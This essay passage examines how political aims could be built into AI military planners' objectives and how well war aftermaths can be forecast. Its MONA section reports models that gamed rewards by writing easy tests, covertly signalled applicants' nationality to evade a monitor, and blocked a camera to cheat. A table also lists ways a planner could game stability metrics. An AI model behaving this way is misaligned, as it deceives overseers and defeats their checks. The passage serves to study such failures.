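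The war could still end on terms that vindicate Cooper. Iran's losses may yet lead it to concede more than it would have in February, which is possible under the bargaining model. But by early December those losses had not produced an agreement, and Iran's control of the strait gave it bargaining leverage it did not have before the war.

### Gaza and the argument over who would govern it

Israel used AI for large-scale targeting in Gaza before the United States did so in Iran. Its Gospel and Lavender systems combined intelligence and recommended targets, and Arquilla argues that the people who gave final approval tended to defer to the systems. In Gaza, too, the fighting went on without an agreed plan for what would follow.

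In the Gaza war, however, Israeli ministers argued openly about the missing postwar plan. In May 2024 Defence Minister Yoav Gallant said publicly that he had been asking the cabinet since October who would govern the territory after Hamas and had received no response. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied that talk of postwar arrangements was empty until Hamas was defeated. Benny Gantz, a member of the war cabinet, demanded a plan by 8 June and resigned when he did not get one. The ministers had known about the question for months, and they disagreed about the answer because it involved Palestinian rule, Israeli occupation and the survival of their own coalition. Neither a better targeting system nor a slower one would have resolved that disagreement.

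A ceasefire has been in place for more than a year, but Israel's army still occupies much of Gaza and strikes it regularly. Israel has not yet approved a US-backed road map for disarming Hamas and withdrawing Israeli troops.

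## How can political aims be built into a planner's objective?

Israel's ministers did not agree on a political aim in Gaza. Even when leaders do agree, their staff must still build the aim into the objective of any AI planner they use. Five methods could help, but most of the evidence for them comes from puzzles, vehicles and small computer games, so applying them to war is speculative.

The Fast and Slow plans from earlier can serve as the example throughout this section. Under Fast, the force drives straight for the enemy capital. The plan scores 90 points on the battle alone and has a 0.19 chance of both victory and a stable country. Under Slow, the force secures towns on the way. That plan scores 80 on the battle and has a 0.45 chance of achieving both.

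### Planning backward from the settlement

In backward planning, a staff starts with a condition that must hold after the war and works back to the present, asking at each step what has to be true just before. The staff cuts any operation that serves none of these conditions. Micciche similarly urges states to design military operations to achieve their political objectives.

Suppose that elected councils must be running the country's towns a year after the fighting. The police then have to be on the streets in the first month, so they must still be in their posts when the front line passes. That requires troops to reach the towns before the police flee, with orders to leave the police in place. Slow has an operation for each of these steps, but Fast has none between the border and the capital. A staff working backward from the councils would notice the gap.

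A written list of conditions also helps leaders decide when to stop. From 425 BC, Athens rejected several Spartan peace offers even though, in Micciche's account, it had already achieved its political objectives. It later lost the war. A list would have shown the Athenians that they were now fighting for different aims, though it would not have restrained them by itself.

Backward planning can also make the search easier. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, give the example of a robot looking for a bedroom at the end of a long hallway. The robot could go many ways from its starting point, but only one route leads into the bedroom, so planning backward from the bedroom is simpler. Peace may have a similar bottleneck if only a few people can sign an agreement and make soldiers obey it.

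Ren and colleagues tested GPT-4o on three kinds of puzzle and found that it planned worse backward than forward. In a game of rearranging stacked blocks, it solved 39.5 percent of the problems working forward and 20.5 percent working backward. It did better when the researchers had it swap the start and the goal and then plan forward. Having the model try both the original and the swapped puzzle and check its own answers raised its success rate to 48.5 percent. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. A staff could still easily copy the method by requesting one plan that starts at the border and another that starts at the settlement.

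Unlike the steps in a puzzle, the steps in a war plan can fail. If a plan depends on five conditions in a row and each has an independent 0.8 chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 0.33. Backward planning doesn't reveal this unless someone estimates the chances. A staff can also keep the operations it already wanted and attach political aims to them afterwards, since it can always claim that destroying one more enemy corps serves "security". The planners of the 2003 Iraq invasion had political conditions for ending Phase IV, the postwar phase, but still assigned no unit to guard the ministries.

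### Adding a terminal value

Engineers often use model predictive control, in which a machine plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then measures the result and plans again. A short plan is quick to compute but leaves out whatever happens after its last step. Engineers usually correct for this by adding a terminal value, which is a score for the state in which the plan ends.

In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simulated truck on a busy highway. They first trained a separate system to estimate the later cost of being in a given position, then added its estimate to the end of a three-step plan. The truck had no collisions and the lowest overall cost of all the versions they tested, including one that planned without a terminal value and one that followed the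 trained system alone.

In general, the planner scores a plan of N steps as

points earned during the N steps + γᴺ × V(situation at the end),

where γ is the discount factor and V is the terminal value. If V were exactly right, and no constraints applied beyond the horizon, a planner looking one step ahead would choose as well as one that looked ahead forever.

For Fast and Slow, let the horizon be the end of combat, with no discounting and victory still worth 100 points. If a stable settlement is worth w, a win under Fast leaves a situation worth 0.2w and a win under Slow leaves one worth 0.5w. Allowing for the chance of winning, the scores are

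Fast: 90 + 0.95 × 0.2w = 90 + 0.19w

Slow: 80 + 0.90 × 0.5w = 80 + 0.45w

| Value of a stable settlement (w) | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 20 | 93.8 | 89 |
| 40 | 97.6 | 98 |
| 100 | 109 | 125 |

As before, Slow wins once w is above about 38. The planner needs information about the day combat ends, such as whether the police are at work and who commands what is left of the enemy's army, but it does not have to simulate the years after the war. COA-GPT's simulator contains only units, a river and bridges, so V cannot be calculated from it.

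*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) shows the same trade-off on a small scale. A robot had to clear a block out of the way to finish its current task. A planner that considered only that task put the block on a spot that the next task needed, so the robot had to move it again. A planner that also estimated the work future tasks would take did a little more at the start and put the block where it wouldn't interfere. Slow's 10-point disadvantage in battle is comparable to that extra initial work.

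The method fails if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the planner estimates that Fast has a 40 percent chance of leaving a stable country, when the true chance is 20 percent. With a settlement worth 100 points, Fast now scores 128 and Slow 125, so the planner picks Fast even though it counts the settlement at full value. The officials who expected Iraq's police to keep order would have supplied a similarly optimistic estimate. Searching through more plans makes the problem worse, because the search tends to find the plans whose aftermath the planner overrates most.

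The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that terminal values are hard to compute and that engineers usually use machine learning to estimate them. Designers can train a self-driving truck on as many simulated highways as they want, and the truck corrects small errors each time it replans. A war planner has far fewer examples of war's aftermath to learn from, and replanning after the capital has fallen will not restore a police force that has collapsed.

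### Requiring a minimum chance of peace

Some leaders may be unwilling to assign a point value to a settlement. They can instead set a constraint, such as a chance of at least 0.4 that the plan produces both victory and a stable country. The planner then chooses the plan with the best battle score among those that qualify. Slow qualifies with a 0.45 chance, but Fast has only a 0.19 chance and is excluded. Fast would be excluded even if it scored 1,000 points in battle, because a higher battle score can't make up for missing the minimum.

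Hamze and colleagues gave their truck a similar rule. It has to keep a safe distance from other vehicles with at least a set probability, so it must leave more room when it is less certain where they will be. A military staff could also leave a margin. If it thinks its forecasts might be 0.1 too high, it should require an estimated chance of at least 0.5, and then Slow fails as well.

When no plan qualifies, leaders learn before the war that the available forces cannot achieve the aim. This is useful, but it also tempts staff to adjust the numbers. The Fast plan would meet the 0.4 minimum if someone raised its chance of stability after a win from 0.2 to 0.43, and the higher estimate might be hard to disprove in a crisis.

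A minimum also gives the planner no reason to exceed it. Suppose the planner finds a plan with a battle score of 88 and exactly a 0.4 chance of victory and stability. It would rank this plan above Slow. But if a stable settlement is worth 300 points, the new plan is worth 208 and Slow is worth 215. Combining the minimum with a terminal value would solve this, though leaders would still have to decide how many points a settlement is worth.

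Constraints on physical actions are easier to enforce than constraints on probabilities, because artillery crews can check on a map whether a shell would land near the waterworks, but nobody can observe a 0.4 chance of peace. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) combined hard limits with a learned terminal value on an industrial robot arm that had to reach around obstacles. The limits kept the arm safe even in situations unlike those in the terminal value's training data. Similarly, a rule protecting the waterworks would hold even if the campaign planner's forecast of the aftermath was badly wrong.

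Nobody can write a rule for everything an army should leave alone. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) make the same point about constraints in general and look for a substitute.

### Charging for losses that cannot be undone

A planner can instead lose points for the damage it does on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty, β × d, from the reward, where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot won't break a vase to save a few steps when crossing a room, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette, which a rule against all irreversible acts would forbid.

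In a campaign, the penalty could cover the things that a settlement will need. The chances in this table are invented:

| What the settlement needs | Chance of losing it under Fast | Chance of losing it under Slow |
|---|---|---|
| A working police force | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ministries that can open | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Court, land and payroll records | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Leaders who can sign terms and enforce them | 0.5 | 0.2 |
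| Expected number of losses | 2.6 | 1.0 |

With a penalty of 10 points per loss, Fast scores 90 − 26 = 64 and Slow scores 80 − 10 = 70. Slow scores higher whenever the penalty is more than 6.25 points per loss. The planner has to predict only what the fighting will destroy, which is probably easier than predicting whether the country will be stable.

If the measure of damage only records whether the world can return to its original state, the robot loses as many points for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. A war can never return to its original state once someone has died, so every plan would receive the maximum penalty. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues instead measures how many possible states have become harder to reach. Turner and colleagues measure how much an action changes the machine's ability to pursue other goals.

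Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in SafeLife, a computer game in which an agent earns points by building or removing patterns of cells and can accidentally destroy other patterns. Across four tasks, the agent with the penalty caused between 28 and about 75 percent of the damage that an ordinary agent caused. It also earned 11 percent more reward on the hardest task, though it earned less on another. When the researchers made the penalty large enough, the agent stopped moving. Slow would reach that point at 80 points per loss, when its score would fall to zero, the same as staying at home. Staying at home might be wise, but leaders should decide that openly instead of leaving it to whoever sets β.

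A planner also needs a baseline against which to measure damage. If the baseline is the starting state of the world, the planner loses points for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one of Krakovna's test games, a robot takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person cannot eat it. An army whose planner used this baseline might try to keep a hated police chief in office when the townspeople tried to remove him.

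A subtler problem arises if the planner compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that opens a door to leave a house. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot loses points for opening the door, but once the door is open, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the robot gains nothing by closing it. Similarly, once the regime had fallen in Baghdad in April 2003, doing nothing would lead to looting, so a planner with this baseline would have assigned no benefit to guarding the ministries. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the beginning.

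Their 2020 method also rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, which suits an army whose government will later need to negotiate and rebuild. But it gives every possible future goal the same weight, and in a war some possibilities are better ruled out, such as the enemy rearming or reopening its torture prisons. Someone still has to decide which institutions the settlement needs, and the list may change if a leader turns out to be the main obstacle to peace.

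More recent work has not removed these difficulties. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that such measures work mainly in simple worlds that the agent can observe completely, and a battlefield is neither simple nor fully observable. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects and less often tried to train the agents to avoid them.

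*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that could do each other favours, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. The penalty reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also reduced the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. Telling the agents what their earlier actions had broken seemed to help them find safer ways to grant a favour. A campaign planner could receive similar reports, for example that yesterday's strike had cut power to a hospital.

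*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by how easily the agent can undo them. Switching off a city's electricity is reversible, destroying a transformer can be repaired at a cost, and killing a leader is permanent. Even a better planner cannot reduce the harm of a permanent act after it has happened. People can only give the planner more options that can be undone or have it postpone the irreversible ones. In the war with Iran, a planner that postponed irreversible actions would have delayed the strikes on Iran's leaders, though the delay might have given them time to hide.

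### Judging each step for its long-run effect

All the methods so far leave a planner free to find long chains of actions that score well for reasons nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train AI systems that avoids this. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent tries to do well only on its next step, and an overseer adds points for how useful that step seems for the future. The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest value of

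immediate reward + overseer's approval,

and has no incentive to set up a reward that it would collect later.

Suppose five towns lie on the road to the capital and bypassing each one saves 2 points, which accounts for Fast's 10-point lead. If a settlement is worth 100 points, securing all five towns improves the chance of peace enough to add 26 points, or about 5 per town. A judge who sees this awards 5 points for each town secured. The planner then secures each town because it gains 5 points and gives up only 2, so it carries out the Slow plan while looking only one town ahead.

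Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured score rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

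In the second experiment, a model summarized loan applications, then used only the summaries to decide whether to approve them. The applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the invented data, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. Unlike the model trained with MONA, the model with ordinary training learned to covertly signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others.

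The third was a small grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent could push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the project's published data that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of games. An agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 percent of the time.

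A war planner that earns points for calm towns could cheat in a similar way. It could first redraw the reporting boundary to exclude a town's most violent district, then later collect points for calm in the rest of the town. Ordinary training could reinforce this trick, but under MONA, redrawing the boundary would earn nothing unless the judge thought it was a good idea in itself.

The method depends heavily on the judge. A judge who assumes that the police will stay at work whatever the army does sees no benefit in securing towns, so the planner bypasses all five. Heath replaced the perfect judge in the grid game with one that had learned from examples. The agent still didn't cheat, but in the best run it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath's training runs lasted no more than 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might improve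 the result.

Letting the judge see outcomes can undo the protection. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a second, fixed model made from the summaries, the first model again learned to hide nationality in them. The judge has to approve a step based on whether it looks sensible, not on the result it produced. This restriction is awkward for a military staff, which most wants to learn from results.

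MONA also does not prevent bad actions that are rewarded within a single step. An air strike on a government's leaders is one step, and if the judge approves it by mistake, the planner will recommend it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough to evaluate accurately. During training, the judge can take weeks over a difficult case. A staff using an already trained language model can copy this step-by-step evaluation only by reviewing the model's proposals one at a time, which soon becomes impractical. Reviewing 500 targets a day at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours of work daily.

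Finally, an agent limited to steps that people understand will miss some excellent plans that people don't understand. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct. MONA may be more attractive in war planning, because a commander has good reason to reject a campaign that nobody on the staff can explain.

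### What would count as a better peace?

Each method needs some way of telling whether a country is stable. The most detailed American attempt is *Measuring Progress in Conflict Environments (MPICE)*, a manual that the U.S. Institute of Peace, the Army's stability operations institute and the Army Corps of Engineers published in 2010. Stottler Henke, a software contractor, counts about 800 measures in it. When the manual came out, members of both parties in Congress were complaining that the strategy in Afghanistan lacked clear goals, as the U.S. Institute of Peace acknowledged.

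MPICE covers security, politics, the rule of law, the economy and social well-being. In each area, it compares what drives people to violence with the ability of local institutions to deal with it peacefully. A country moves from stability that foreign troops impose, through stability it maintains with some outside help, to a peace that sustains itself. MPICE is meant to measure outcomes, because American agencies had tended to count outputs such as schools built and police trained.

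The data come from official statistics, opinion polls, expert panels and analysis of the media. Most measures have a plus or minus sign to show which way they should move. Some have a "d" because the right direction depends on circumstances. For example, more weapons seized could mean that the police are working well or that more weapons are entering the country.

People use such measures to follow events, and they can notice when a number improves for a bad reason. An AI planner that earned points for the same numbers would have an incentive to find those bad reasons:

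| MPICE measure | Desired direction | How a planner could improve it without improving the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on government forces | Down | Keep the forces in their barracks |
| Share of territory that armed groups control | Down | Occupy empty desert and leave them the cities |
| Weapons handed in per demobilizing fighter | Up | Register fewer fighters |
| Public dissent after security forces use violence | Down | Ban demonstrations and funeral processions |

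Some of these tricks would show up in other MPICE measures. A ban on funerals, for example, might reduce public confidence in the security forces, which the manual measures with polls. Using many measures therefore helps, but a planner that maximizes their average will still focus on the ones that are easiest to improve. A better safeguard may be for the staff to score plans on one set of measures and a separate office to judge the results on another set that the planner never sees. Farquhar and colleagues similarly used hidden tests to show that the model's programs had got worse.

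It is unclear how well such measures work, even without an AI planner to exploit them. GSDRC's *Indicators for conflict stability security justice and peacebuilding*, a review that includes MPICE, found that the quality of the evidence on indicators varies greatly and that few evaluations exist. The contractor NSI helped collect several rounds of MPICE data in Afghanistan. Leaders may also ignore the results. Micciche writes that the White House and Congress disregarded many reports from the American inspector general for Afghanistan on how badly things were going, while the army kept winning its battles.

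### What does the plan set aside for the aftermath?

A simpler check, which works for any plan whether a person or a machine wrote it, is to see which forces and how much money and time it assigns to the period after combat. Adding pages about reconstruction takes nothing away from the battle, but a brigade that guards ministries cannot also join the attack. If the planner has neglected the settlement, these allocations should show it.

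For Fast and Slow, the answers might look like this:

| Assigned to the period after combat | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Brigades ready to keep order on the first day | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Money for police pay and urgent repairs | None until a later request | $2 billion, already approved |
| Time before the troops go home | 30 days | 12 months |

Checking the plan for the invasion of Iraq would have given a mixed result, because particular units were assigned to the oil fields but none to the ministries. Anyone who checked in March 2003 could have seen this gap without predicting an insurgency.

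A plan can pass this check and still fail in practice. It may count the same brigade toward both pursuing the enemy and guard duty. Help may arrive too late, as it would have under the plan for Iraq, which sent civilian administrators to Baghdad after 120 days. Or someone may cancel a deployment, as Rumsfeld and Franks did with the 1st Cavalry Division's. The plan should therefore name each unit, give its start date, and state who has the authority to reassign it.

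Large resources do not guarantee a good peace. The United States kept troops in Afghanistan for almost twenty years, and the Taliban still won. A plan that assigns few resources to the postwar period has not necessarily neglected it. If the enemy's government stays in place and accepts terms, its own police may keep order, and a few foreign observers may be enough. A plan that relies on those police should identify them, explain who will pay them and why they would stay at work, and keep some troops in reserve in case they go home, as Iraq's did.

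## Can the aftermath of a war be forecast well enough to plan for it?

A planner can count the settlement, through a terminal value or some other method, and still choose badly if it can't tell which plan makes a settlement more likely. With accurate forecasts and a settlement worth 300 points, the Slow plan from earlier beats the Fast plan by 215 to 147. Now suppose the forecaster cannot tell the plans apart and gives both a 0.35 chance of stability after a win:

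Fast: 90 + 0.95 × 0.35 × 300 ≈ 190

Slow: 80 + 0.90 × 0.35 × 300 ≈ 175

The planner picks Fast, as it did when its objective left out the settlement. The forecast of 0.35 is right on average, since the true chances are 0.2 for Fast and 0.5 for Slow. But it misses the difference between the plans, which the choice depends on.

### Simulated countries

In the years after the invasion of Iraq, Western armed forces tried to estimate such differences with software. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the COMPOEX (Conflict Modeling, Planning, and Outcomes Exploration) program, which combined models of a country's politics, armed forces, economy, society, infrastructure and information (PMESII). A planner entered a series of actions, and the software estimated their effects on the country. Such tools can follow hundreds of variables week by week over many years, as Kott and Morse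 (2016) explain in *The Role of PMESII Modeling in a Continuous Cycle of Anticipation*. No team of analysts could write out that much detail in a practical time.

The British counterpart was the Peace Support Operations Model (PSOM). *The Peace Support Operations Model* (Gaffney and Hanley, 2010) describes it as a population-centred wargame with human players that represents the many agencies and factions involved in stabilizing a country. Its developers drew on social science, economics and psychology. In 2011 British defence scientists took the model to Afghanistan to help planners in the NATO-led force there, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MoD Scientists Help Shape Afghanistan Operations* (2011).

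The fullest public account of such tools in use concerns a 2009 American study of a friendly country, "Country-Y", that faced a threat of insurgency. The planners looked ten years ahead and used COMPOEX, PSOM and several other models. One team played the government and the countries helping it, another played the insurgents, and a third played groups within the population. Each team wrote plans covering several years, and modelers ran them through the software to the end of the ten-year period. A panel of experts then decided what would happen, considering the software's estimates but free to ignore them. The modelers could adjust the software when its estimates differed sharply from the experts' views. Kott and Morse believe this was the first large study to use several such tools systematically for practical planning.

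Because the experts' judgment was final, the study could not show whether the software's forecasts were accurate. Adjusting a model to agree with the panel brings it closer to the panel's opinions, which may be wrong.

Other evaluations had a similar limit. *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (Kott, Hansberger and colleagues, 2015) describes a series of COMPOEX experiments, each involving dozens of experts from several agencies. *A Human-Centered C2 Assessment of Model and Simulation Enhanced Planning Tools* (Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber, 2014) used a two-week planning event to judge the system by what it helped planners produce and how it affected their understanding. These are reasonable tests of a planning aid, but a planner can understand a situation better, feel more confident and still expect the wrong aftermath.

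The 2009 thesis *Ascertaining Validity in the Abstract Realm of PMESII Simulation Models* analysed more than 75,000 PSOM runs of a scenario based on the Iraq war. It identified the factors that matter most within the model and recommended possible uses for it. Runs like these can show, for instance, that the simulated population reacts strongly to the number of patrols. Finding out whether people in Basra would react the same way requires data from Basra, no matter how many simulations are run.

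Combining models adds another difficulty, because an error in one can spread to those that use its output. An economic model, for example, might supply unemployment figures to a model of unrest, which then supplies the number of rioters to a model of policing. The National Academies' *Common Challenges in IOS Modeling* lists linking social models and validating them among the problems that modelers need to solve for the armed forces. *Simulations for Comprehensive Operations* reports that modelers had built many simulations of societies, but that comparatively few had informed actual operations.

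DARPA's later *Causal Exploration* program began from complaints that existing tools needed expert modelers to set them up and interpret the results, and relied on databases that weren't updated automatically. Today's language models could probably do much of the setup, interpretation and updating, but a causal model that is updated every day can still be wrong about what causes what.

### Last year's violence as a guide to next year's

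Statistical systems look for patterns in past violence instead of simulating a society. The best known is ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which forecasts deaths from armed conflict by country and by small squares on a map. Researchers can compare its forecasts with what happened, which the builders of COMPOEX could rarely do with theirs.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) proposes a model called ShapeFinder and compares it with ViEWS, which it treats as the best open benchmark, along the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. ViEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 squares and ShapeFinder in 8. Only 7 squares had that many, so at least 12 of the 19 ViEWS warnings were false alarms. The ViEWS forecast also looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths, so it seems to have added little here to the simplest baseline, which is to expect last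 year's violence in the same places. This is a single example from a paper that promotes a competing model.

In a broader test, research teams had to forecast the number of deaths in every country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Their forecasts were due by the end of June 2024, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), one of the entries. The forecasts therefore extended at most twelve months ahead.

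The organizers asked for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each, because a single number leaves out the cases that matter most. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of a war that would kill 1,000 people next month and a 90 percent chance of no deaths. The most likely death toll is zero, but a forecaster who gives only that number provides no warning of the war. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) makes this point about places with little previous violence, where the best single forecast tends to be close to zero.

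An invasion creates this problem. A system trained on deaths in Iraq in 2002 would have had little basis for predicting where insurgents would fight in 2004, because the invasion had removed the government that controlled those places.

### Experts looking 25 years ahead

A settlement has to last much longer than twelve months. Very few studies have tested forecasts over such long periods, because researchers have to collect the forecasts and then wait for the outcomes. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last outcomes became known in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues then scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

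The score was the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a person who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

| Subject of the forecasts | Share of cases that changed within 25 years | Specialists' average error | Generalists' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
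| Border changes and secessions | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons did clearly better than generalists. Over 10 and 25 years, they also easily beat the simple rules of predicting no change and of giving every country the average rate of change, even though the second rule had the benefit of hindsight because it used the rate that actually occurred. On borders and secession, both groups beat the average-rate rule, but specialists did no better than generalists, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

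The question of who will control a territory after a war is more like the border questions than the nuclear ones, so an army that consults regional specialists may gain less than it hopes when it looks decades ahead. Still, the results show that some useful forecasts are possible beyond a few years.

Both conclusions are tentative. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent roughly a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the period was relatively calm. They warn that experts who dismiss a rare disaster will have the best record until it happens.

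The study also found that forecasters who saw some risk of a peace collapsing in the first five years mostly raised their estimates for longer periods by less than the compounding of yearly risk requires. For example, if a peace has a 10 percent risk of collapse each year, its chance of surviving is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 after five years and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 after ten. A computer can easily correct this mistake if the estimate of yearly risk is about right.

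### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

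A separate benchmark gives a similar result. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of the benchmark's questions come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. However, the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions.

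These questions resolve within months. Typical spring questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock listing by mid-March, according to Metaculus. The summer tournament began on 18 May and stopped opening questions a few weeks before 1 September (Metaculus, 2026). A question about whether a ceasefire signed that summer would hold for five years could not be scored until 2031.

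Testing the systems on past wars would be quicker but hard to do fairly. The training text of a current language model includes accounts of the looting of Baghdad, so a good "forecast" of it would show only recall. Researchers would need a model whose training text ends before the war, and such a model would probably be weaker.

Comparing AI with human forecasters also doesn't show how accurate either is. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy. On very hard questions, AI and professionals could score about the same because both are mostly guessing, which is a real possibility when they forecast the aftermath of an invasion.

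### What would happen, and what would this plan cause?

Even an excellent forecaster of events may be a poor adviser on which plan to choose. A forecaster estimates what will happen, given everything governments are likely to do, but a planner has to know what would happen under Fast and under Slow. The army will carry out at most one of them, so nobody can score the forecast for the plan that leaders rejected.

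Past wars are a misleading substitute, because commanders choose their plans to suit the enemy. Suppose that Slow is better everywhere, but that commanders usually choose Fast against orderly countries and Slow against divided ones:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stability in an orderly country | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance of stability in a divided country | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of its wars fought in orderly countries | 80% | 20% |
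| Chance of stability across all its wars | 0.42 | 0.38 |

A system trained only on the bottom row would put the chance of stability at 0.42 when an army used Fast, and over many wars that forecast would be accurate. But a general who used it to choose a plan would pick Fast and do worse in every country.

The standard remedy is to separate orderly countries from divided ones before comparing the plans, but this leaves few cases to compare. Suppose historians find ten fast invasions and ten slow ones that are comparable, and that two of the fast ones and five of the slow ones left a stable country. Those are the true rates in the main example, yet if the plan made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in Slow's favour about one time in six. Detecting the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take around 40 invasions of each kind. Downes had to go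 back two centuries to collect his cases of foreign-imposed regime change, and few of the older ones resemble a modern invasion closely enough to count.

Simulations such as COMPOEX were attractive partly because a user could run two plans on the same imaginary country and see the effect of each. Whether those effects resembled what would happen in the real country depended on how accurate the model's rules were, which the modelers could rarely check.

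### How much accuracy does the choice require?

Ranking two plans takes less knowledge than predicting what either will lead to. Suppose a forecaster detects only a fifth of the true difference between the plans, giving Fast a 0.32 chance of stability and Slow 0.38. Slow still wins, by about 183 to 181. If the forecaster instead overestimates each plan's chance by 0.2, Slow wins by 269 to 204. That is almost the same margin as with perfect forecasts, because an error shared by both plans nearly cancels out.

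Some evidence suggests that people can rank cases well even over long periods. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a further analysis of Tetlock's data, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists did so 97 percent of the time and generalists 89 percent. For border changes, the figure was at least 75 percent over every period. But the forecasters were ranking different countries, such as Pakistan and Sweden, which are much less alike than two plans for invading the same country.

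The 2003 assumption that Iraq's police would stay at work was of the more harmful kind because it hid the difference between plans. A forecaster who shared it might give both plans a 0.5 chance of stability, and Fast would then score higher, by about 233 to 215.

Simulations can be useful even when their numbers are wrong. Kott and Morse concede that such tools will never be accurate enough to use as straightforward predictions, even though Kott helped test one, COMPOEX. They value the tools partly because a user who disagrees with an estimate has to explain why, and may state an assumption that nobody had written down. For example, an officer who rejected a forecast of looting in Baghdad would have had to say that the police would prevent it, and a colleague could then have asked what would happen if the police went home.

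The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Multi-Dimensional Modeling for Irregular Warfare* is more hopeful, arguing that a model of the Iraq war that included people's behaviour would have exposed the power vacuum that followed. Perhaps it would, but the land command's planners had warned of that vacuum without such a model. Their commander needed spare troops to act on the warning more than he needed a better forecast. Guarding ministries, paying the police and securing weapons depots are sensible precautions in most invasions, and a staff can plan for them without knowing how likely an insurgency is.

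Rough forecasts become dangerous when a computer searches a very large set of plans. Suppose each estimate of stability is typically off by 0.15 in either direction. A planner choosing only between Fast and Slow would still pick Slow about seven times in eight. Now add 1,000 plans that are really no better than Fast, each with its own independent error. The most overestimated of them will appear to have a nearly 0.7 chance of stability and score about 285, well above Slow's 215, so the planner will almost always choose one of the added plans over Slow. In practice, similar plans would share some of their errors, which would reduce the effect. A staff can reduce it further by using rough forecasts only on a short list of plans that differ for clear reasons.

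Once the fighting has stopped, planners can also avoid relying on long forecasts. In Kosovo in 1999, the United Nations and NATO kept a three-year plan that allowed for several routes to a political solution, but worked toward specific conditions three to five months ahead. Kott and Morse recommend a similar cycle, such as an 18-month plan that managers revise every three months. AI forecasters have performed well over roughly those intervals, so they may be more useful for running an occupation than for deciding whether to begin one. Decisions that cannot be reversed three months later still depend on a long-range forecast, however poor.

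## Who should set the political aim and decide when to stop?

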